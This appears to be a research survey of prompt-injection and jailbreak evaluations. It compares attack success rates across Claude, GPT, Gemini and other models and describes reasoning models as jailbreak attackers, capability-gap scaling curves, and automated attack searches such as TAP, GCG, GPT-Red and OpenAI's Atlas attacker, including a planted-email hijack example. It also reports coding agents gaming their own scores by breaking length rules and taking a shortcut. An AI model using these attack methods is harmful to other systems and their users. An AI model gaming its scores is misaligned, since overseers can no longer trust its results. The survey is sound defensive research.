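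The table below gives its results with thinking on and no added safeguards. The first column gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, for a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan. The other columns give the share of individual attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser.

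| Model | Gray Swan set, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.7% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

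The models' ranking depends on the surface attacked. Sonnet 5 was the most vulnerable of the four on the Gray Swan set, but the least vulnerable in coding and in the browser. Attacks on Mythos 5, a more capable model, succeeded less than half as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan set, but about 30 times as often in the browser. A single robustness score would hide both results, as would a single claim about whether capability makes models safer. Thinking also lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding but raised it in the browser.

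The word "adaptive" covers different kinds of test. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's automated attacker optimised its attacks on the 14 test cases themselves. In the coding test, it had optimised its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. The coding test therefore partly measures whether attacks developed against earlier models also work on new ones, and a model with different weaknesses from its predecessors could do well without being more robust.

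Success rates can also differ because the test changed, so only models tested on the same version can be compared. In the browser test that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time with thinking on. In the July card, the rate for the newer Opus 4.8 is 31.5%, but Anthropic had replaced the 389 scenarios with 129 others, chosen so that the agent always saw the attack, and had run the agent in a different product.

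Safeguards can remove most of the differences between models. One kind, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks dangerous tool calls. With both switched on in the browser test, attacks succeeded once in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 and never against the other three models, including Mythos 5. These figures help people choose a product, but they barely measure how the models themselves respond to an injection.

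Safeguards are less effective on other surfaces. In computer use, they reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% when the attacker had 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat.

### Why two hundred attempts do not always succeed

The same test of Opus 4.6, like CAISI's repeated attacks, shows that attempts are not independent. With thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 200 attempts would be almost exactly 100%, but the attacker succeeded in only 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%). It never succeeded in the other three, even though it could learn from its failures.

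Opus 5 is a more extreme case. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios.

The average success rate per attempt shows how often an attacker who chose a scenario at random would succeed. For an attacker who can look for a weak point, the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded matters more, as does the success rate within those scenarios. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 of 129 scenarios, but in those 11, about 40% of attempts worked.

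A defence can appear to help on one measure and hurt on the other. With probes, the share of coding attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

### Comparing one developer's models with another's

Anthropic's July card also includes results for other companies' models on the Gray Swan set, which has 1,130 attacks across 28 new scenarios from a later round of the public competition. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, and the others come from the card.

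| Model | Developer | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Differences between developers were large here, as in the March competition. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Sol was the most capable and most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, but it was only slightly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

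Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, the interfaces that customers' programs use. Those endpoints may include filters that outsiders cannot see or switch off. Such filters would make the other models look more robust than they are, so they can't explain why Claude did better. But because filters may be present, it is impossible to tell how much of a competitor's score came from the model itself.

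The choice of attacks could affect the ranking in either direction. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, and a set chosen this way will be hardest on models that resemble the ones participants attacked. For this reason, Anthropic warned against comparing the other models directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been in the competition that produced the attacks. After the first competition, Gray Swan also gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. A company that trains on such attacks may improve more against familiar styles of attack than against new ones.

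All the models in this comparison had thinking switched on, so the differences between them can't come from whether reasoning was enabled, though they could come from how each model uses it.

### Newer models and ageing attacks

Fixed sets of attacks become less informative as models improve. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. A score near zero on an old set can mean that a model resists injections in general, or only that developers have dealt with the attacks in use when the set was made.

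Results from newer attacks suggest that the second possibility is often closer to the truth. PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, runs a benchmark called *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks based on recent real-world cases in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. In November 2026, PromptArmor listed an ASR of 10.0% for Claude Opus 5 with five attempts, while the model's ASR on the Gray Swan set was 2.0% with 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures were 33.3% and 20.0%. The tasks and software also differ, so the age of the attacks is only one possible reason for the higher rates. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable.

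Recent models from the leading American companies had the lowest rates on this benchmark: 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are about two to four percentage points, so Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is clearly lower than Fable 5.2's, but the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could be due to chance. At the high end, the rate was 91.4% for Grok 4.5, though it fell to 33.3% for Grok 4.7.

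A newer version was not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro had an ASR of 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, so its results can't show whether more reasoning would raise or lower these rates.

Developers' figures for their latest models are even harder to compare. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic used a different test when it measured a 3.1% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on one attempt, so the similar rate of 2.87% implied by OpenAI's figure for indirect injections is not evidence that the two models are equally vulnerable.

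Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. However, it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into a conversation, as Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. Pasted text arrives in the user's own message, so a model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results may still treat pasted instructions as the user's request.

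## Experiments with reasoning models as attackers in conversation

Researchers have also used reasoning models as attackers that try, in conversation, to talk another model out of its refusals. Most of these experiments test jailbreaks, so the target's ability to complete a long task matters less than it does in hijacking.

### Four attackers and nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instructed four reasoning models to get harmful answers out of nine other models. They wrote 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons. Each attacker received one set of instructions containing the request, then held a ten-turn conversation with each target without further human help. The target could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's reasoning. Three judge models scored each reply for harm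 from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target. Each request was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten replies per conversation, so it had 360 chances to succeed. The headline rate is therefore a poor guide to how likely a single conversation is to work. The share of individual replies that got the top score was low, ranging from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

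The attackers also differed greatly. The second column below counts the requests for which an attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets. The last column is out of 6,300 replies per attacker.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90.0%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.1%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
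| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.9%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The choice of target mattered even more. Together, the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from DeepSeek-V3 on 63 requests, from GPT-4o on 43, from o4-mini on 24 and from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two. Their combined success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet was therefore 2.86% after four conversations per request.

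Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to. It also confused its role with the target's and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded, cited safety concerns and withdrew. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average score despite succeeding on slightly fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1.

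These results therefore reflect both an attacker's skill and its willingness to attack. Training a model to refuse the attacker's role could lower the success rate and the average score without making the model worse at persuasion.

### Was reasoning responsible?

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3. They gave it the same instructions on ten randomly chosen requests, and only 4 of the 900 replies received the top score. At the reasoning attackers' rates, about 20 to 70 would have. They concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

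The comparison between R1 and V3 is good in some respects, because DeepSeek developed both from the same base model and V3's weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse to attack. But Hagendorff and colleagues had refined the instructions through extensive testing with reasoning models, and V3 might have done better with instructions written for it. R1 also went through different training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the reasoning it wrote during each conversation. Reasoning was clearly not enough to make a model the better attacker, since V3 had a higher average harm score (0.89) than the reasoning model Qwen3 235B (0.55). A cleaner test would run one attacker with thinking on and off, which Gemini 2.5 Flash allows.

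The reasoning models also had more help than the term "autonomous" implies, because their instructions covered how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive tactics. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attack did not appear to work. The attackers mostly used the suggested tactics, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, and added few of their own. Reasoning may have helped them choose and combine tactics, but the experiment provides little evidence that it helped them invent new ones.

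A result from *ATTCK-R* (2026), a system for long jailbreak conversations, also suggests that a supply of good tactics can matter more than planning. Adding a structured model of how the conversation might develop raised an existing method's average attack success rate from 60.8% to 63.8%. Adding a curated set of tactics produced the largest gain of any component.

A simple defence removed most of DeepSeek-R1's advantage. Hagendorff and colleagues attached a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for or built towards something harmful. In a test of this defence on ten requests, only 5 of 900 replies received the top harm score, and R1's average fell from 1.84 to 0.86, about the same as V3's without the defence. They did not test whether the reminder also made the targets refuse harmless requests. The attacker could also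 adapt its tactics to the reminder only within a conversation.

### Attack success and the capability gap

A larger study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025), varied the capability of both the attacker and the target, testing more than 600 pairs of models drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The researchers first retrained the attackers so that none would refuse to take part. In each pair, the attacker then tried up to four automated jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. Each pair's score was the success rate of its best method.

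More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam used in the INFUSE study (rank correlation above 0.84). More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and the success rate fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

Panfilov and colleagues combined these two trends into a curve. They converted both exam scores and success rates to logits, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%:

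logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The capability gap, δ, is the difference between the two models' scores on this scale:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. For a typical target in the study, the fitted curve was

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 0.62, about the same as the best attacker in the study, has a logit of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. A target that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41, so the gap is 0.90. The table gives the prediction for this target and two stronger ones.

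| Target's score | δ | 1.73δ − 0.79 | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | −2.34 | 9% |

An attacker facing an equally capable target therefore fails on more than two-thirds of requests, even with 25 attempts at each. The attacker would need to score about 0.72 to have an even chance of success against a target that scores 0.62.

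Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the relationship held for models they had not used to fit it. They fitted a curve only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, and it closely matched the success rates of attacks on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any of the attackers. This is good evidence that the curve applies to more than one model family.

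However, the typical curve does not describe every model. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the curve. The Llama 2 models tended to refuse too much, including some harmless requests, and the smallest Llama 3 model appears to have been trained against attacks. Safety training can therefore move a model well away from the curve. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

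The curve also depends on the attack method. TAP, which grows a tree of candidate prompts and discards the weak ones, generally remained effective over wider gaps than the other three. A better method would raise the predictions in the table even if the models stayed the same. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training a weak model specifically to attack could have a similar effect, because its exam score would barely change.

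Their forecast for human attackers is more speculative. They treat a person as a model that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The curve then gives a 31% success rate against an equally capable model and about 11% against a model that scores 0.95. But an exam score describes a human tester poorly, because a tester can learn from one success and reuse the idea on other requests.

### Social skills and the missing test of reasoning

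Attackers' scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, including psychology and philosophy, predicted their success better than their scores on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. However, all the correlations were high, because a model that does well on one part usually does well on the others. A multiple-choice psychology test also doesn't measure whether a model can persuade anyone. The result is therefore a reason to test persuasion directly.

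The curve may not apply as well to reasoning models. Written reasoning helps most with problems such as mathematics and programming, so it could raise a model's overall exam score without equally improving the skills that matter in a jailbreak conversation. Qwen3 235B could reason at length but was a poor attacker because it revealed its plans.

The study cannot settle this because none of its attackers was a reasoning model. They were Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained to write long reasoning before answering. Some of the attack methods prompted them to explain their next step, but that is a much weaker form of reasoning. The study used closed reasoning models only as targets. The curve therefore measures the uplift from general capability, and the effect of reasoning in an attacker with a given exam score is unknown.

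### More thinking time for the attacker

Another way to strengthen an attacker is to use more computation on each attack. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, did this with non-reasoning models. Their system repeatedly wrote a batch of prompts and measured how close each one came to working. One model call then explained why some prompts were better than others, and another turned the explanation into new instructions for the attacker. The system kept the most promising sets of instructions and went back to earlier ones when the new ones were worse.

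The measure of progress was how likely the target was to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. This is useful even when every prompt fails, because one refusal may be much closer to success than another. A human or model could not detect that difference by reading two flat refusals.

The table shows attack success rates against Llama-3-8B on 50 requests for a weaker and a stronger attacker model. PAIR revises one prompt at a time based on the target's replies.

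| Method | Vicuna-13B as attacker | Mixtral-8x7B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP | 18% | 76% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 64% | 88% |

The weak attacker did almost as well with the guided search as the strong one did with PAIR. Better search can therefore make up for much of a difference in capability, which the exam-based curve would not predict.

Running PAIR for more rounds helped little without the extra information. PAIR normally stops after three rounds. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, only 11% of its successes came in the last 12, compared with 37% for their own method. After a few refusals, PAIR's prompts tended to drift away from the original request, so they avoided refusal but no longer asked for anything harmful.

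Sabbaghi and colleagues describe their method as giving attackers more "thinking time", but the planning was in the software that directed the search, not in written reasoning like that of DeepSeek-R1. The method also required access to the target's word probabilities, which are usually not available for commercial models.

To attack commercial models, the researchers ran the search on open models and sent the resulting prompts to the commercial ones. Sending only the best prompt succeeded on 10 to 14% of requests against o1-preview. Sending every prompt from a search guided by three open models together succeeded on 56%, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. A search could produce 240 prompts for each request, so some of the increase came from making far more attempts.

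*MT-JailBench* (2026) found the same problem in other tests of jailbreak conversations. Even with equal budgets, the choice of attacker model can affect the results. In *Fair ASR* (2026), replacing one 7-billion-parameter attacker with another of the same size changed a method's average success rate by up to 10.8 percentage points.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether an attacker model does better when it can learn from its earlier attempts. They had the same model try to make a target break its standing instructions, either in independent attempts or with the result of each attempt shown to it before the next. For the same number of attempts, the attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results, so it benefited from studying its failures as well as from trying again. This advantage grew as the number of attempts increased.

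### Adaptive and static attacks on recent Claude models

Newer models resist most, but not all, of these methods. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight Qwen models modified to remove their refusals. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree that a reply was harmful.

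| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated revision (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR tests covered a different subset of the requests for each model. The fixed disguises included encoding the request, splitting it into pieces and putting it in a ready-made role-play.

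Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed disguises, although the percentages exaggerate the difference. This is because a single TAP attempt could include many prompts, while each disguise counted as its own attempt. Franco tried six disguises on every request. If each of the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 was on a different request, the disguises together succeeded on 1.0% of requests, still far below TAP's 8.52%.

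The ability to adapt does not fully explain this gap. PAP rewrites the request once and never sees a reply, yet it did almost as well as TAP against Fable 5.1. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models also came in its first round, before the attacker had seen any response. In these attacks, a model writes a plausible context for each request, whereas a fixed disguise looks much the same every time. Developers can train a model to recognise familiar disguises, but a request for help with research or fiction may be genuine.

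Later rounds added fewer successes, as Sabbaghi and colleagues also found for PAIR. In this study, TAP stopped after three rounds and had no measure of how close a refused attempt came to succeeding, so the result doesn't show that gains would shrink as quickly in a search with better feedback.

Fable 5 appeared stronger partly because it often didn't reply. It gave a non-empty response to only 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got a response, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that the two models are about equally resistant to search when they respond. But the models responded to different sets of prompts, and Fable 5 may have given empty replies to the ones most likely to work. The success rate across all attacks is also a better measure of protection,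 because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

Across TAP and PAP combined, attacks succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1, however, when one or two of the five judge votes were enough to count an attack as successful. Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule.

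However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the attacker may account for some of the increase from Fable 5. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped all the methods about equally, whereas PAP's success rate rose 18-fold and TAP's less than doubled. Sabbaghi and colleagues' results cast doubt on that argument, because replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker raised TAP's success rate by 58 points but their own method's by only 24. Franco did not attack Fable 5 again with the newer model, which would have shown how much of the change came from the target.

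The study did not compare attackers with thinking on and off, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of reasoning either. But it does show that a modest open model can sometimes jailbreak much stronger targets without an expert's help.

### Do stronger attackers erode everyone's safety?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models is better at undoing the safety training of other models. The capability curve supports this for targets that stay the same. For a target that scores 0.62, the predicted success rate rises from 9% with an attacker that scores 0.40 to 31% with one that scores 0.62 and 68% with one that scores 0.80. A company that keeps using an old model therefore becomes less safe as better attackers appear.

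But if the target also improves to 0.80, the prediction returns to 31%. Under this model, the outcome depends on which side improves faster. The results for Claude 4 Sonnet also count against a general decline in safety, since it resisted almost all the conversations that succeeded against models of about the same age. Hagendorff and colleagues tested only one generation of attackers and targets, so they could show that current reasoning models are capable attackers but not that safety was falling from one generation to the next.

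GPT-Red is the clearest case of an attacker and its defenders improving together, though mainly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, to attack a varied group of other models while those models trained to resist. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original task. In smaller experiments with this method, later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking all versions of the defender. Defenders trained against an improving attacker also became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

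Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, versus 13% for the human testers. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red had advantages that few outsiders would have, often including access to the target's word probabilities.

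OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the same kind of test, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. Earlier models in the series had also done progressively better. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 failed on direct prompt injections one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model four months earlier. A developer can therefore use a stronger attacker to make its own models more resistant to attack.

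These gains may not carry over fully to other attackers. GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so it has an advantage in tests where GPT-Red is the attacker, even with new scenarios. On the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, which suggests a much smaller improvement than OpenAI's figures do.

The benefits also go mainly to users of the newest models from developers that do this training. Anyone can use a new open-weight model to attack an older system, whose operator may not have GPT-Red or the means to retrain. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest their deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

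## Automated searches for new attacks

The attackers in the last section mostly worked on one request at a time. An automated search can instead build on the results of hundreds or thousands of trials to produce something reusable, such as a program that generates attacks, a planted text that works on many tasks, or a model trained to find new attacks. Almost any search finds more if it runs longer, so to show an improvement, a new method has to beat older ones using the same amount of compute.

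### Coding agents that write attack programs

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers from MATS, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Imperial College London and other institutions asked coding agents to improve a family of attacks that involve no persuasion. These attacks add a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to a prompt and keep adjusting it until the target model produces an output the attacker has chosen. If the chosen output is t_1, …, t_T and the added string is x, the search tries to minimise the loss

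L(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | prompt, x, t_1, …, t_{i−1}).

The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more probable. Most of these methods use the target model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes will lower the loss, so the attacker needs its weights. They work directly on open-weight models but not on commercial models whose weights are secret.

The agents wrote programs that searched for attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. They had the code and results for 33 published methods, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new search program, ran it, and used the score to decide what to try next. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

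One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that checks whether messages break a safety policy. The attacks tried to make it output an empty reasoning section followed by a verdict that the message was harmless, so a successful attack also stopped it from reasoning about the message. Claude developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 19 of the 40 past the model (47.5%). Claude's best methods from two independent runs got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it.

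This comparison somewhat favours Claude, which had 100 rounds to adapt its methods to this target, while the existing methods came from the literature. The researchers also chose the best method from each run by its success on the same 40 requests, which tends to overstate how well the method would do on new requests.

A second experiment compared the agent, Claude, with a stronger baseline. Claude had to make three small models output random sequences of ten tokens, a task that rewards good searching and is unrelated to safety. The researchers also used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, to improve 25 of the existing methods, running 100 trials for each method, or 2,500 in all. Optuna can adjust a method's settings, but it can't read the code or combine two methods. Claude beat Optuna's best result on its sixth try, and its best method eventually reached a loss about ten times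 lower.

The researchers then used these methods to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, output one particular word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best method tuned by Optuna succeeded in 82%. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so their methods were useful beyond the original task. However, the researchers still had to run the search programs on Meta-SecAlign's own weights to find strings that worked. Part of the difference in success rates may be because Claude developed its methods on three models, while Optuna tuned the older ones on only one.

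### Recombination, invention and cheating

Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Claude's best method for random sequences merged variants of earlier methods and then went through dozens of changes to their settings. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned how to restart a search that had got stuck. When the researchers gave Claude only one basic method instead of all 33, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full set, although it could still look for other methods on the internet.

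The researchers found no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. They suspect that their set-up limited the agents by requiring a complete attack run for each idea, whereas a person can try out half-formed ideas. An attacker does not need a new kind of algorithm, however, if the literature already contains techniques that nobody has combined.

General capability poorly predicted which agent would do best. The table gives the loss of each agent's best method for random sequences on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Lower losses are better, and the last column gives the loss on sequences the agents had not seen.

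| Agent or tuning program | Loss, development sequences | Loss, new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Optuna, best existing method | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

The row for GPT-5.5 leaves out its lowest score. Within eight attempts, the agent noticed that the added string was long enough to contain the chosen output, so it could start the search with that output already in the string. This shortcut gave a loss of 0.04 on new sequences without improving the search method, but it did worse than Optuna's best method on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut.

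Claude also began to game the score late in one run on the safety filter, when it had run out of real improvements. It made the added string longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and reused the best string from earlier rounds. Its score on the development request improved greatly, but the changes did not help on new requests. Measuring a search only by its own score can therefore show an uplift that doesn't exist.

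### From single words to tool calls

Getting a model to output one word is much easier than getting an agent to send an email to the right person. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested automated searches on 80 AgentDojo cases, where the agent had to use its tools to complete the attacker's goal. They compared GCG, the basic method that Claudini's agents set out to improve, with TAP, the tree search in which one model writes readable attacks and another scores them.

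TAP did better than GCG even without access to the target's weights, succeeding 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, compared with 23 to 24% for GCG. The weights seem to have helped GCG very little, since a version that chose replacement tokens at random did about as well. Claudini's stronger methods might do better, but Claudini did not test them on agents with tools.

The same experiments also isolate the uplift from a better attacker model. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with GPT-5 and with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker and kept everything else the same. In one version, the attacker wrote a separate injection for each case. In the other, it wrote reusable text that could be placed around any goal and had to work across many tasks.

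| Target | Type of injection | ASR, GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR, GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Written for one case | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reusable | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Written for one case | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Reusable | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker helped a little with single cases and a great deal with reusable injections, which require finding something that many tasks have in common. GPT-5-mini's more frequent refusals may explain part of the difference. Sometimes an attacker wrote an injection that warned the target it was an attack. Both attackers are reasoning models, so the comparison measures the effect of a larger, more capable model, not of reasoning itself.

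GPT-5-mini guided the search by scoring each attack on whether the target's first response showed an intention to follow the injected goal. Only 52% of the attacks it counted as successful against Qwen3-4B actually succeeded, and only 29% of those against GPT-5. In many of the failures against Qwen3-4B, the agent tried to carry out the goal but could not complete it.

### Transfer to new tasks and models

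Hofer and colleagues developed the reusable injections on 18 cases from three AgentDojo suites and kept the travel suite for testing. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the tasks used in the search. Against GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of tasks within those three suites but never on travel tasks.

This may be because different kinds of injection worked on each model. A generic claim of authority was often enough to hijack Qwen3-4B, whatever the user had asked for. GPT-5 usually ignored such claims. The injections that hijacked it looked like ordinary content for the task, or like a step the agent had to complete before continuing, so they depended more on the setting. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details instead of acting.

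Attacks found with GCG transferred poorly between companies' models. The researchers took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B in 20 cases and tried them on seven other models without further searching. Reusable strings succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on the much larger Qwen3-235B. The rate was 22.3% on the thinking release of Qwen3-235B, which is weak evidence that reasoning helped the model resist, since that release was trained separately. On other companies' models, the rate was 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

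They did not test whether TAP's readable injections transfer between models. These may transfer better, as the human-written attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 did in the March competition.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

A developer can train a model to be good at searching for attacks instead of starting a new search for every target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites where the user is logged in. While it reasons, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns all of the agent's actions and written reasoning. The attacker uses this to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version.

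OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and then makes the choices behind successful ones more likely. This suits attacks on long tasks because it doesn't require a score for every step. For example, an injection meant to make an agent carry out a bank transfer may succeed only after the agent takes dozens of actions, and the result may be clear only at the end. Gradient-based searches such as GCG, by contrast, need a measure that improves a little with each small change.

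Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a batch in which every attempt fails has no successful attack to reinforce. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that an injection either triggers the right tool call or fails, and that random strings almost never succeed. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1.6% of 16-attempt batches would contain a success. Against a weaker target, with a 1 in 20 chance, 56% would. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) uses this idea to train an attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets.

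OpenAI demonstrated its attacker with a planted email in a simulated user's inbox. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. During the task, the agent read the email, took its instructions as genuine and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says that the attacker can steer agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

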